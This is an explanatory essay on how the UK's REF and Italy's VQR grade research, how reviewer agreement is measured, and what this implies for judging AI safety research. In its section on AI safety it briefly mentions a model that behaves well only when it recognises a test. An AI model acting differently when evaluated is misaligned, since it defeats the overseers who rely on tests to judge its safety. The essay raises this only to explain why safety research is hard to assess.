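# What national research assessments reveal about judging the quality of AI safety research

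## What is a national research assessment, and why is its grade a proxy?

In a national research assessment, a state periodically grades the research of its universities, often to divide funding. The United Kingdom held its first in 1986 and now runs the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics read a large selection of the universities' work and sort it into quality levels. Italy runs the Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca (VQR), which has relied more on citation counts. Researchers have studied both exercises closely, partly because so much money depends on them, and there is now a long record of how experts grade research and how universities respond.

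AI safety research, the study of how to understand, prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, has no such national assessment. Funders, conference committees and AI companies still have to judge its quality, and they use much the same evidence: what experts think of a paper, where it appeared, and how a method scored on a test. Universities have had decades to learn how misleading such evidence can be.

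### How an output gets its stars

The next REF will finish in 2029. Research England manages it for the four public funding bodies of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The REF team published the final rules on 11 November 2026, and *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) puts their length at about 531 pages. Under the final version of REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), universities submit their work in 34 subject areas, called units of assessment. Each unit has its own sub-panel of expert reviewers. Four main panels supervise the sub-panels, covering medicine and the life sciences; the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics; the social sciences; and the arts and humanities.

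For each unit, a university submits individual pieces of research, such as articles or books, called outputs, which count for 55% of the result. Engagement and Impact, worth 25%, consists of case studies of the effects that research has had outside the university. The remaining 20% is for the research environment, which panels judge from written statements backed by data on doctorates and research income. A statement for the whole university supplies 60% of the environment score and a statement for the unit supplies 40%, or 12% and 8% of the overall result. Outputs used to count for more, with a share of 65% in REF 2014 and 60% in 2021, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Contribution to Knowledge and understanding*.

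The outputs rules of REF 2029 (2025), in their January 2026 version, set the number of outputs at 2.5 for each full-time post, so a department with 40 such posts submits 100. The university chooses which ones. It doesn't have to include work from every member of staff, but it must explain why if more than five outputs come from one person. Panels therefore see what a department believes to be its best work, and a department that picks badly will look worse than it is.

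Almost anything that comes from research can be an output. The rules define research as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". Software, datasets, performances and laboratory reagents qualify alongside articles and books, and panels are not allowed to mark an output down for its format.

Members of the sub-panel then grade each output on originality, significance and rigour. In REF 2021, originality meant how far the work made an important and innovative contribution to knowledge. Significance meant its actual or potential influence on scholarship, policy or practice, and rigour meant intellectual coherence and sound methods. The members combine all three into one grade, so a careful study of a small question can receive the same number of stars as an ambitious but slightly less rigorous study of a large one.

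There are four starred levels. Four-star work is "world-leading" on the three criteria. Three-star work is internationally excellent but falls short of the highest standards, two-star work is recognised internationally, and one-star work is recognised nationally. Anything lower is unclassified. For 2029, the four main panels have agreed on shared definitions for the first time. REF 2029 (2026) presents the new wording as more inclusive of different disciplines, with no change to the quality expected at each level.

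Under the *Main Panel B supplementary criteria* from an earlier REF, reviewers in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics judged whether work was "world-leading" by looking for "evidence of, or potential for" characteristics such as setting an agenda, great novelty in techniques or results, or major influence on a field. REF 2021's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* makes "world-leading" an absolute standard within each unit of assessment, so a sub-panel could in principle give four stars to everything it reads, or to nothing. A university may submit the same output to two units if it fits both. Each sub-panel then grades it separately, and the rules allow the two grades to differ. For example, a paper on the economics of AI regulation could get four stars in economics and three in law.

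To help reviewers, universities may add a statement of up to 300 words where an output's contribution is not evident from the output itself. Reviewers in medicine, the life sciences, the physical sciences and engineering will also use data on how often other papers have cited a work. Roberts notes that only one social science sub-panel will use such citation data and that the arts and humanities panels will use none. Assessment staff may use AI for internal administration, but people still judge quality.

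The sub-panel turns its grades into a quality profile, which gives the percentage of work at each level. A typical profile for outputs might be 40% four-star, 45% three-star and 15% two-star. The REF team combines this with the profiles for impact and environment, using the weights above, so the 40% of outputs at four stars contributes 22 percentage points to the overall four-star figure. Universities must submit by noon on 24 November 2028, the panels work through 2029, and the results come out that December. The public sees the profiles and a list of the submitted outputs, but not the grades of individual papers. Universities cannot appeal.

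### How stars become pounds

The four funding bodies use REF results to help decide how to distribute about £2 billion of public money a year, each with its own formula. Universities receive the money as a block grant, which they can spend on research as they see fit. England's formula gives four-star outputs a weight of 4, three-star outputs a weight of 1, and lower grades a weight of 0. It then adjusts for department size and subject cost, since a chemistry laboratory costs more to run than a history department.

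A department with 100 outputs and the profile above would earn 205 units for them:

| Grade | Meaning | Weight | Outputs | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four star | World-leading | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Three star | Internationally excellent, short of the highest standards | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Two star | Recognised internationally | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| One star | Recognised nationally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclassified | Below the national standard, or not research under the rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
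| Total | | | 100 | 205 |

If the panel had given five of the three-star outputs four stars, each would have brought in three more units, raising the department's total by 15 units, or about 7%, to 220. Moving five outputs from two stars to three would have added only five units, and moving them from two stars to one would not have changed the total. The total therefore depends mostly on the boundary between excellent and world-leading, which the official definitions define least clearly.

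Universities submitted about 185,000 outputs to REF 2021, when outputs carried 60% of the weight. If 60% of the current £2 billion is divided among that many outputs, and the average output earns 2.05 units, as in the example, one unit is worth roughly £3,200 a year. A four-star output would then be worth about £12,700 a year, about £9,500 more than a three-star one. These figures are probably too high, because the funding bodies share out part of the £2 billion on other grounds, such as how much research income a university gets from charities. They are also averages, and subjects differ widely. The results of REF 2021 have shaped funding since the academic year 2022–23, and those of REF 2029 will replace them in 2030–31, which makes eight years of payments. Even at half the estimate, a paper graded four stars rather than three would bring its university about £38,000 more over that time.

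The total grant does not grow when grades rise. If other departments across the country each moved five outputs up to four stars, each unit would be worth less, and a department whose grades stayed the same would lose money. So universities have reason to care about each other's grades as well as their own. The exercise also has effects beyond the grant. Writing as deputy chair of the REF's steering group, Cross said in *Clear and collaborative REF 2029* that it "influences careers, strategies and investment".

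### The Italian design

A national agency, ANVUR, runs Italy's VQR and appoints a group of experts for each broad area of research. In the exercises covering 2004–2010 and 2011–2014, the groups in the natural sciences, engineering and medicine did not read most of the articles they graded. They applied a formula that combined the number of citations an article had received with an indicator of how often other papers cited the journal. When the two figures conflicted, as with a much-cited article in a rarely cited journal, the experts sent the article to reviewers. In the humanities, and for books generally, reviewers did the grading throughout. The exercise for 2015–2019 moved towards peer review in all areas, with citation figures as background in fields that used them. In the 2011–2014 exercise, an output in the top class scored 1 and one in the next class 0.7, a smaller drop than in England's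 funding weights, where a three-star output earns a quarter of what a four-star output earns. The results help determine the performance-related part of the state's grant to universities. ANVUR also had a sample of articles graded by both methods, so the VQR allows a direct comparison of reviewers with a formula, which the REF mostly does not.

### What the grade stands in for

A funding body wants to know whether research findings are true, whether others will build on them, and whether anyone will be better off. Neither exercise measures these directly, so the funding body has to rely on a busy reader's opinion or a number from a citation database. Both are proxy measures, meaning observable things that people use in place of a quality they cannot observe directly. A star grade is a proxy for the quality of research, and a citation count is often used as a proxy for a paper's influence.

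The REF timetable shows how large the gap can be. Outputs for 2029 must have appeared between January 2021 and December 2028, and the panels will grade them during 2029. A reviewer could be judging the significance of a paper that came out a few weeks or months earlier, before anyone has had time to repeat the experiment, let alone use the result. This is presumably why the REF defines significance to include the capacity to influence as well as actual influence. A recent paper's grade is largely a forecast. The impact case studies, by contrast, describe effects between August 2020 and July 2028 and may draw on research going back to 2008, so the designers of the REF evidently accept that the consequences of research can take well over a decade to appear.

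Some grades have little to do with quality. If a university asks for a long book to count as two outputs and the panel refuses, the missing second output is graded unclassified, unless the university has named a reserve. The same happens when auditors remove an output that does not belong in its unit. Readers of a results table cannot tell these grades from those given to bad papers.

A benchmark is a fixed standard against which something is scored. For AI models, it is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule. ImageNet, a well-known benchmark in computer vision, measured how often programs made mistakes when sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The REF's "world-leading" level is also meant to be a fixed standard, but it has no answer key. Reviewers rely on their own understanding of the level, so the panel has to keep their judgments consistent.

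Any proxy or benchmark can be judged on its reliability and its validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If two reviewers separately give the same paper three stars, and they keep agreeing on other papers, their grading is reliable. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A measurement can be very reliable and still have little validity. Anyone who looks up a paper's citations in the same database on the same day will get the same number, so the count is about as reliable as a measurement can be. Yet Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* later retracted, has a great many citations, a large share of them from people explaining what was wrong with it. Its citation count is a good measure of the attention it received but a badly misleading measure of its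 quality.

Reliability limits how valid a grade can be, at least for a single paper, but doesn't guarantee that the grade is valid. If a paper's grade depends mostly on who happened to read it, the grade can't provide much information about the paper.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people know they are being measured and aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. An example from research is a journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. Librarians once found it useful for judging which journals people used. After authors and universities began to choose journals by impact factor, some editors started asking authors to add references to the journal's own recent articles, which raised the impact factor without improving the articles.

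### Error, bias and gaming

A grade can be wrong because of random error, because of a bias that reviewers share, or because someone has deliberately worked on it. The remedies differ, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A simple model keeps them apart. Write the grade that reviewer *j* gives to output *i* as

g_ij = q_i + b_i + e_ij

where q_i is the output's real quality, b_i is any error that all the reviewers make about that output, and e_ij is the error peculiar to this reviewer on this occasion.

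The last term is random error. One reviewer is generous, another has read three better papers that morning, and nobody can predict whether a grade will be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* reviewers has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the typical error of one reviewer. If single reviewers are usually off by half a star, the average of four will usually be off by a quarter of a star. Errors can also cancel across a department's outputs. If the panel wrongly lowers five four-star outputs and wrongly raises five three-star ones, the department still has 205 units, even though ten outputs have the wrong grade.

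Random grading errors cancel out less reliably in money than in stars because England's funding weights are so steep. Suppose a paper that deserves three stars has a 20% chance of being graded one level too high and a 20% chance of being graded one level too low. On average it will earn 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4 units, when it deserves 1. A paper that deserves four stars can only be graded too low. If that also has a 20% chance of happening, the paper will earn an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 units, when it deserves 4. So even with unbiased reviewers, random mistakes would shift money from departments with a lot of four-star work to departments with mostly three-star work.

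The middle term, b_i, is shared bias, which averaging does not reduce. If everyone on a sub-panel is inclined to trust papers from famous journals, or to find an unfamiliar method unconvincing, ten reviewers will agree on the wrong grade as readily as two, and their agreement may make them look very reliable. If the example department loses five of its four-star grades to this bias, and no other grades are wrongly raised to offset the loss, it drops to 190 units. A department that specialises in the unfamiliar method would lose far more. Detecting the bias requires evidence from outside the panel, such as what later became of the papers.

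Gaming is when the people under assessment raise the grade without raising the quality, typically by finding out what pushes b_i up and supplying more of it. An optional 300-word statement can make the grade more accurate if it tells a reviewer something true and important that the paper left obscure. But a university may also hire a good writer to make ordinary work sound like the start of a new field. If that lifts five outputs from three stars to four, the department gets its 15 extra units though nobody has done any better research. Better research would have earned the same 15 units, and encouraging it is part of the purpose of the exercise. A funding body cannot tell from the profile alone whether it has paid for better research or better-written statements.

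Choosing what to submit can have this effect even if nobody means to cheat. A department that picks the 100 papers it expects to score best will favor papers with a high q_i or a high b_i, since both raise the expected grade. The more selective it is, the more its submission will benefit from the panel's blind spots as well as from good work.

### Why the quality of AI safety research is hard to see

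AI safety research includes ways of training a model not to deceive its users, tools for reading what goes on inside a neural network, and tests for dangerous abilities. Some of this research has results that anyone can check. If a researcher claims to have stopped a chatbot from giving out instructions for a weapon, other people can try to get them. But much of the field concerns future systems, so researchers can't measure outcomes directly, as a medical researcher can by counting deaths in treated and untreated groups. Someone who proposes a method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors can try it on today's models, or on weak models set to watch stronger ones, but then has to argue that the result will carry over. The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence for the method, since there might have been no disaster anyway. Good behaviour in a test is also inconclusive,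 because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get the same score as one that always behaves well.

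## Would a second pair of reviewers give a paper the same grade?

Suppose two reviewers separately grade the same hundred papers and give 60 of them the same number of stars. Whether that is impressive depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Say each reviewer gives four stars to 40% of papers, three stars to 45% and two stars to 15%. If they assigned those grades at random, both would give four stars to 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of papers, three stars to about 20% and two stars to about 2%, so they would agree on 38.5% of papers by chance.

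Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, discounts this lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two reviewers, kappa is (0.60 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385), or about 0.35. Perfect agreement has a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance has a kappa of 0. The example is realistic. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), in *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?*, calculated that two different articles picked at random from REF 2021 had a 38.5% chance of sharing a grade.

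Plain kappa treats a gap of two stars as no worse than a gap of one, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With c grades, the usual linear weights give two reviewers who are d grades apart a credit of 1 − d/(c − 1). With three grades, they get full credit for a match, half credit for a gap of one star and none for a gap of two. Average credit then replaces agreement in the formula. In the example, reviewers grading at random would average about 0.63. If the real reviewers are never more than one star apart, they average 0.80, and their weighted kappa is 0.46. If a quarter of their 40 disagreements are gaps of two stars, they average 0.75, and their weighted kappa falls to 0.32. Whoever calculates a weighted kappa has to choose the weights, and the choice can change the result.

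### Two experiments in Italy

ANVUR, the Italian agency, added together grades from a formula and grades from reviewers, so its totals were fair only if an article would have received much the same grade by either method. In both the 2004–2010 and the 2011–2014 exercises, the agency tested this by taking a random sample of about a tenth of the submitted journal articles, with each subject represented in proportion to its size, and setting out to grade every sampled article both ways.

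Two members of the subject panel each picked an anonymous reviewer. The reviewers graded the article separately, and the panel members then settled on a final peer-review grade. In the first experiment, the reviewers could see the article's citation count and its journal's impact factor. Except in economics and statistics, they did not know which articles belonged to the experiment, because these were mixed in with others they were grading for the real exercise. ANVUR ran the second experiment after the exercise had finished, so everyone knew what it was for.

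Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, recalculated the results from the raw data, using weights that ANVUR had devised.

| | 2004–2010 exercise | 2011–2014 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles submitted | 99,005 | 77,159 |
| Articles in the sample | 9,199 | 7,667 |
| Possible grades | 4 | 5 |
| Kappa between the two reviewers | 0.27 | 0.24 |
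| Kappa between peer review and metrics | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The same, with no credit for articles that lacked a grade from either method | 0.23 | 0.21 |

If a kappa of 0.27 were an unweighted kappa for the reviewers in the opening example, they would agree on about 55% of papers, compared with 38.5% by chance. The samples were too large for sampling error to explain such low figures, and agreement was low across subjects. In the first experiment, the kappa between reviewers ranged from 0.17 in agricultural and veterinary science to 0.33 in mathematics and informatics, except in economics and statistics, where it was 0.39. In the second experiment, it was only 0.09 in civil engineering.

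Reviewers elsewhere do not do much better, even under good conditions. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, looked at *SciPost Physics*, a journal that publishes its reviewers' scores. They chose theoretical physics because a qualified reviewer can probably follow a whole paper, which is often impossible in a biology paper with a dozen specialist authors. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers. It was 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour, the same three criteria the REF uses. Reviewers agreed hardly more about rigour than about originality, even though an argument either holds or doesn't. Most of the disagreements were small, with 86% of the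 pairs of scores the same or one point apart on a six-point scale.

Low agreement isn't always a sign of bad reviewing. Thelwall and Hołyst point out that an editor may deliberately choose one reviewer who knows the mathematics and another who knows the application, in which case both may be right even if their verdicts differ. This is a good defence of a journal, where an editor reads both reports and decides what to do about them. It is a weaker defence of a national assessment, because the panel has to reduce the reports to a single grade, which might have been different if the panel had happened to pick two mathematicians.

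### Adequate agreement or weak agreement?

In its official report on the first experiment, ANVUR described the agreement between reviewers and metrics as "more than adequate" and concluded that it fully justified using both methods. After the second experiment, the agency called the agreement modest but significant.

Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), in *Do they agree?*, disputed the first of these conclusions. They had asked ANVUR for the raw data in February 2014 and had received no reply two years later, so they worked from the published tables. They argued that, under statisticians' guidelines for interpreting kappa, agreement was unacceptable, poor or at most fair in every field except economics and statistics. ANVUR later released anonymized data, and Baccini and colleagues concluded from both experiments that the agreement was weak at best.

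The labels are only conventions, and sensible people could disagree about whether 0.34 is "fair". It seems more useful to judge the number against ANVUR's purpose, which was to show that an article's grade would not depend on the method used to grade it. A kappa of 0.34 is far from showing that. Random disagreement between the methods might still have cancelled out in a university's total, but reviewers also gave lower grades on average than the formula did. In the 2004–2010 exercise, the formula was inconclusive for fewer than 1% of articles in one research area and more than a quarter in another, and all of those articles went to reviewers. An area that sent more of its articles to reviewers could therefore expect a lower average for reasons unrelated to the research. The critics have a much stronger case on this question.

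ANVUR's stronger argument was that reviewers agreed with the metrics more than with each other. Members of its staff later argued that combining a reviewer with a formula was more reliable than combining several reviewers, the usual practice. Baccini and colleagues reply that ANVUR found higher agreement with the metrics by leaving out the articles on which the formula was inconclusive, about 17% of the first sample. Reviewers also agreed with each other less on those articles, with a kappa of 0.19 in the first experiment, against 0.28 for the rest. If the inconclusive articles are included and earn no credit, the agreement between peer review and metrics falls to 0.23, below the 0.27 between reviewers.

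That correction is rather harsh, because the formula never graded those articles in the real exercise. But there are simpler reasons to give ANVUR's comparison little weight. The final peer-review grade drew on two reviewers, so it should have contained less random error than either reviewer's own grade and agreed better with any reasonable measure. In the first experiment, at least, the reviewers had also seen the citation count and the impact factor, so some of them may have agreed with the formula because they were looking at the same numbers.

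Baccini and colleagues found that ANVUR's weights also tended to produce higher kappas than the usual linear ones. ANVUR set the credit for a disagreement at one minus the difference between the two scores. In the second exercise the two lowest grades scored 0.1 and 0, so if one reviewer gave an article the lowest grade and the other gave it the next lowest, they still earned a credit of 0.9. There is some logic in this, since a university's average was calculated from the scores.

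Economics and statistics show how easy it is to raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment, since reviewers who look up an article's journal will agree with each other whether or not they have judged the article correctly. In the first experiment, the kappa between reviewers and metrics in this subject was 0.54, by far the highest of any subject, and a group of economists concluded that the two methods were close substitutes. But unlike the other panels, this subject's panel had graded every article by the rank of its journal, using a ranking the panel had drawn up itself. The reviewers knew the ranking and knew that every article they received was part of the experiment. Baccini and De Nicolao called the economics results "fatally flawed". In the second experiment, when economists followed the same procedure as everyone else, the kappa dropped to 0.31.

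The second experiment is also flawed, because some reviewers declined to take part, which left 503 articles without a peer-review grade. About 15% of the medical articles were missing a grade, compared with only about 1% of those in chemistry, although ANVUR maintained that the missing grades were spread evenly across subjects. Nobody knows why the reviewers refused. If they tended to turn down articles they found hard to judge, the true agreement may be even lower than 0.24.

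### Rough estimates for the REF

Nobody has run an experiment like ANVUR's on the REF. The nearest thing comes from articles written jointly by researchers at several universities. The rules let each university submit the article, so the panels may grade it several times.

In *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) compared grades given to the same article. The UK funding bodies had commissioned them to test whether software could predict grades, and had given them the provisional REF 2021 grades of 148,977 journal articles. About a quarter of these were duplicates. Two randomly chosen grades of the same article matched 79.8% of the time.

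That figure overstates how often independent reviewers agree. Within a single unit of assessment the grades matched 98.9% of the time, and in Business and Management Studies they matched for all 2,112 duplicated articles, which is too often for independent grading. The panels had probably noticed most of the duplicates and copied the grade across, and a member of the REF team informally confirmed that something like this had happened. So the researchers turned to Archaeology, where nobody seemed to have checked for duplicates. There, 38 of 44 duplicated articles (86%) had matching grades, and the researchers used that rate to estimate how often two separate gradings within a unit would agree.

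The 86% estimate is shaky. It rests on only 44 articles, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 73% to 94% even if Archaeology were typical, and there is no particular reason to think it is. The method also assumes that any rate above about 95% must result from checking, so it would exclude a subject whose reviewers really did agree that often. If archaeologists did some checking too, 86% is too high.

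In their 2023 paper, Thelwall and colleagues lowered the figure considerably. An article that several universities chose to submit is likely to be unusually good, and the panels may find it unusually easy to grade. In Archaeology, the grades matched for all four articles submitted three times and for 85% of the 40 articles submitted twice. Extending a line through these two points to articles submitted once gives 70%, but one of the points represents only four articles.

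The evidence on disagreement across units is better because panels did not routinely compare grades with each other. Among 8,015 articles that went to more than one unit, the grades matched 58.9% of the time. After a similar adjustment for articles submitted only once, the estimated rate is 54% in the summary of the 2022 report and 53% in the 2023 paper. This estimate also assumes, without testing it, that the units graded the articles independently, although a panel could ask another for advice. If many did, the real rate is lower.

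With chance agreement at 38.5%, these percentages can be turned into approximate kappas:

| Comparison | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same unit, original estimate | 86% | 0.77 |
| Same unit, adjusted for articles submitted once | 70% | 0.51 |
| Different units | 54% | 0.25 |

The last figure is similar to the Italian ones but should be interpreted differently. Two units may disagree about a paper because they look for different qualities in it, which the rules allow. Disagreement within a unit is harder to justify. The cause may not matter much to a university, though, since the department that submits the paper largely determines who will judge it. AI safety has no unit of its own, and a paper in the field could go to computer science, philosophy or politics. Its grade might depend heavily on that choice, whether or not AI safety researchers agree with one another.

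The REF figures also compare pairs of reviewers with other pairs, because two assessors agree on each grade before the whole sub-panel approves it. The Italian kappas compare individuals. A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, predicts the reliability of the average of *n* reviewers from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If we treat the Italian kappa as a reliability, which is only roughly right, the average of two reviewers' grades would have a reliability of about 0.43 in the first experiment and 0.39 in the second. A second pair of reviewers would therefore have predicted the first pair's grade better than one reviewer predicted another's, but still not well.

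Nobody outside the system can improve on the British estimates, because only panel members and the REF team know the grades of individual articles. Thelwall and colleagues received grades in confidence. The 2022 report suggests two reasons for the secrecy. Universities might want to challenge grades they thought unfair, and publication could harm the privacy and mental health of the people who wrote the papers. These concerns are reasonable, but ANVUR released grades with the identities of the articles removed, and the REF could presumably have a sample of articles graded twice and publish the results in the same way.

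### Severe reviewers and inconsistent ones

Two reviewers can disagree about every paper and still have the same opinion of which papers are better. If one gives three papers 3, 2 and 2 stars and the other gives them 4, 3 and 3, their grades never match and their kappa is below zero. Yet anyone who knew that the first reviewer was always one star harsher could correct for it and find perfect agreement. The model in the previous section put everything peculiar to a reviewer into the error e_ij. That term can be split in two:

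e_ij = s_j + r_ij

where s_j is the reviewer's severity or leniency, which is the same for every paper, and r_ij is the inconsistency that remains. Severity is a problem if nobody notices it, but a simple adjustment removes it. No adjustment can remove inconsistency, because nobody can predict its direction for a given paper.

Tymms and Higgins (2016), in *Judging Research Papers for Research Excellence*, measured both in their own department, the School of Education at Durham University. To help decide what to submit to REF 2014, 23 raters read 223 papers by 42 academics and graded them by the REF criteria without discussing them. Most papers had two to five raters. Tymms and Higgins analysed the grades with the Rasch model, which exam designers use to separate the ability of candidates from the difficulty of questions. Here it separated the quality of papers from the severity of raters.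 This works because the raters' reading lists overlap, so two raters who have no paper in common can still be compared if each shares papers with a third.

The raters differed greatly in severity. One of the harshest might have given one star to a paper that one of the most lenient would have given three. Under England's current funding weights, they could disagree about whether the paper should earn any funding. Severity did not seem to depend on a rater's seniority or experience, so a university could not have avoided the problem by using only its professors as raters.

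The results on consistency look much better. Only two of the 23 raters failed to fit the model. For the others, the average correlation between a rater's grades and the model's estimate of the papers' quality was 0.82. That number is somewhat inflated, since each rater's own grades helped to produce the estimate and many papers had only two or three readers. The raw grades are less reassuring. Of the papers with at least two readers, 25% received the same grade from all of them, while 28% received grades two or more stars apart. One paper received grades of 2, 4, 0 and 2 from four raters whom the analysis had found reliable.

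Whole panels also differ in severity. Thelwall and colleagues looked at articles that two REF units had graded differently, and found that Clinical Medicine graded them on average 0.56 stars lower than the other unit (1,522 disagreements), while Sport and Exercise Sciences, Leisure and Tourism graded them 0.55 stars higher (255 disagreements). The REF tries to catch such differences. In 2014 the chair of a sub-panel could see the average and spread of each member's grades and ask for an explanation of anything odd, and the main panels compared the sub-panels. But a reviewer can have a low average because they are harsh or because they were given a bad batch of papers, and units can have similar averages without sharing a standard.

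Tymms and Higgins recommend that candidates for a panel first grade half a dozen papers that other experts have already graded. They also recommend that panels adjust grades statistically for differences in reviewers' severity instead of trying to make all reviewers equally severe, which they think is impossible. That adjustment would require enough papers with several readers, but a significant proportion of outputs in the Education sub-panel of REF 2014 had only one.

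### When all the papers are good

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) offers a statistical defence of peer review. It starts from an earlier study in which new reviewers scored 25 research proposals that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already decided to fund. The study found zero agreement between the reviewers, which other writers took as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

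Erosheva and colleagues object that the result says as much about the proposals as about the reviewers. Reliability, in the sense of the intraclass correlation, is

variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance in error)

Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 across all of a funder's proposals, and that a single reviewer's error has a variance of 2. The reliability is then 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If the funder removes the weak proposals and the variance in quality among the rest is only 0.25, the reliability falls to 0.25/2.25, or 0.11, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before. Similarly, a bathroom scale that is sometimes wrong by two kilograms is accurate enough to distinguish a child from an adult, but not to rank jockeys, who all weigh about the same.

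To test the argument on real data, Erosheva and colleagues took 2,076 applications to the NIH and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), covering the full range from best to worst. One reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 in the NIH data and 0.37 in the AIBS data. The average of three reviewers' scores, which is closer to what a funder would use, had a reliability of 0.61 and 0.64, which counts as good by a common rule of thumb. When they kept only roughly the best 70% of applications, the estimated reliability fell to zero in both sets. The method exaggerates the drop a little, because they chose the best applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes some of the real differences between applications along with those due to luck. Even so, zero agreement about the best applications is compatible with quite useful reviewing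 of the full range.

Both national assessments cover a narrow range of quality. Italian researchers submitted only two or three outputs each, and British universities submit what they think is their best work. In REF 2021, half of all journal articles received three stars and only 1.4% received one. This selection must explain some of the low agreement in both countries, so the Italian kappas don't show that reviewers cannot tell good research from bad. If universities had to submit everything their staff wrote, agreement would almost certainly be higher.

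This argument doesn't make the grades themselves any more accurate, because the job of REF panels is to divide strong work into three-star and four-star work, not to tell good research from bad, and reviewers find distinctions between strong papers hardest. In Durham, too, the raters agreed more about weak papers than about strong ones. If the argument is right, the variance in error is just as large among strong papers as among all papers, and this error decides which side of a boundary a paper lands on.

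Erosheva and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt that the usual procedure separates excellent proposals from very good ones well, and suggest that reviewers might do better if they compared strong proposals directly instead of scoring each one against every imaginable proposal. They also propose replacing reliability with a measure funders could act on, such as the probability that a deserving proposal isn't funded.

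The Durham figures allow a rough version of that calculation. The typical error was between 0.18 and 0.3 stars for papers with four or more readers, and probably more than half a star for papers with one. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve and that a paper's real quality is a quarter of a star above the boundary between three and four stars. With one reader and a typical error of half a star, the paper has a 31% chance of being graded below the boundary. With four readers and a typical error of a quarter of a star, the chance is 16%.

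## Does averaging over many papers remove the error?

Averaging over many papers removes only some kinds of error. The usual defence of national assessments against the evidence on single papers is that, because the funding bodies pay a university for all its outputs together, a grade that is too low for one paper does no harm if a grade that is too high for another makes up for it.

Suppose that 40% of a department's outputs deserve four stars. For each output, there is a 20% chance that the panel gets this wrong, either by withholding four stars from an output that deserves them or by giving four stars to one that doesn't. The share of four-star grades the department can expect is

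0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.44

or 44%, whatever its size. The actual share will vary around that figure by luck. If the mistakes are independent, the typical random error (the standard deviation) for *n* outputs is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), or 0.4/√n.

| Outputs | Deserved share | Expected share | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 44% | 8 points |
| 100 | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| 400 | 40% | 44% | 2 points |

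A larger department's result varies less by chance, but it still centers on the wrong value. With 400 outputs, the department's measured share would be 40%, the correct figure, or lower only about one time in 40.

The extra four points arise even though nobody is prejudiced for or against the department. Only 40% of its outputs deserve four stars, so the panel has more chances to raise a grade wrongly than to lower one. At the same error rate, a department where 20% of outputs deserve four stars would get 32% on average, and one where 60% deserve them would get 56%, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. If the two departments were the same size and a funder divided a fixed sum between them by their four-star outputs, the weaker one would get 36% of the money instead of 25%.

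A funder that knew the error rate could reverse the shrinkage by subtracting 20 points from each share and dividing the result by 0.6. But nobody knows the error rate in the REF, and the division would also make the random errors two-thirds larger.

The table is optimistic in assuming that mistakes are independent. In REF 2021, as Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, explain, just over 1,000 reviewers had to score about 370 outputs each in roughly a year, and they had large gaps in their knowledge of individual topics. The unit that covers library and information science had no specialist in citation statistics among its reviewers, although that is a substantial part of the field. If the same few people read most of a department's work on a topic they undervalue, their mistakes will all go in one direction. Write ρ for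 the correlation between the mistakes on any two of the department's outputs. The typical error is then

0.4 × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

Even if ρ is only 0.01, the typical error for 400 outputs is 4.5 points instead of 2, and no number of outputs will bring it below 4.

### Single papers or whole universities?

A dispute about whether citation counts could replace REF reviewers came to centre on how much averaging can reduce error. It began with *The Metric Tide* (2015), the statistical supplement to an independent review of metrics. The supplement was produced by the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which then distributed funding to English universities and had access to the confidential grades from REF 2014. Its analysts compared the grades of 149,670 outputs with 15 indicators, including citations, journal rankings, downloads and tweets.

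A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Across all subjects, the correlation with grades was 0.25 for a paper's citation count, 0.28 for citations adjusted for the field, and 0.34 for the best of the journal rankings. The correlation between citations and grades was 0.38 for papers from 2008 but only 0.15 for papers from 2013, which other researchers had had little time to cite. Among the 2008 papers, it reached 0.68 in clinical medicine but was slightly below zero in philosophy.

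HEFCE also tested whether citations could identify the four-star papers from 2008. It predicted four stars for papers that passed a threshold of 41 citations. About as many papers passed as had received four stars. Of the 4,930 that passed, 2,495 had four stars, so about half of the predictions were wrong. The method also missed another 2,545 four-star papers. Even for the metric and subject with the most accurate predictions, a quarter were wrong. HEFCE concluded that metrics could not provide "a like-for-like replacement" for reviewers.

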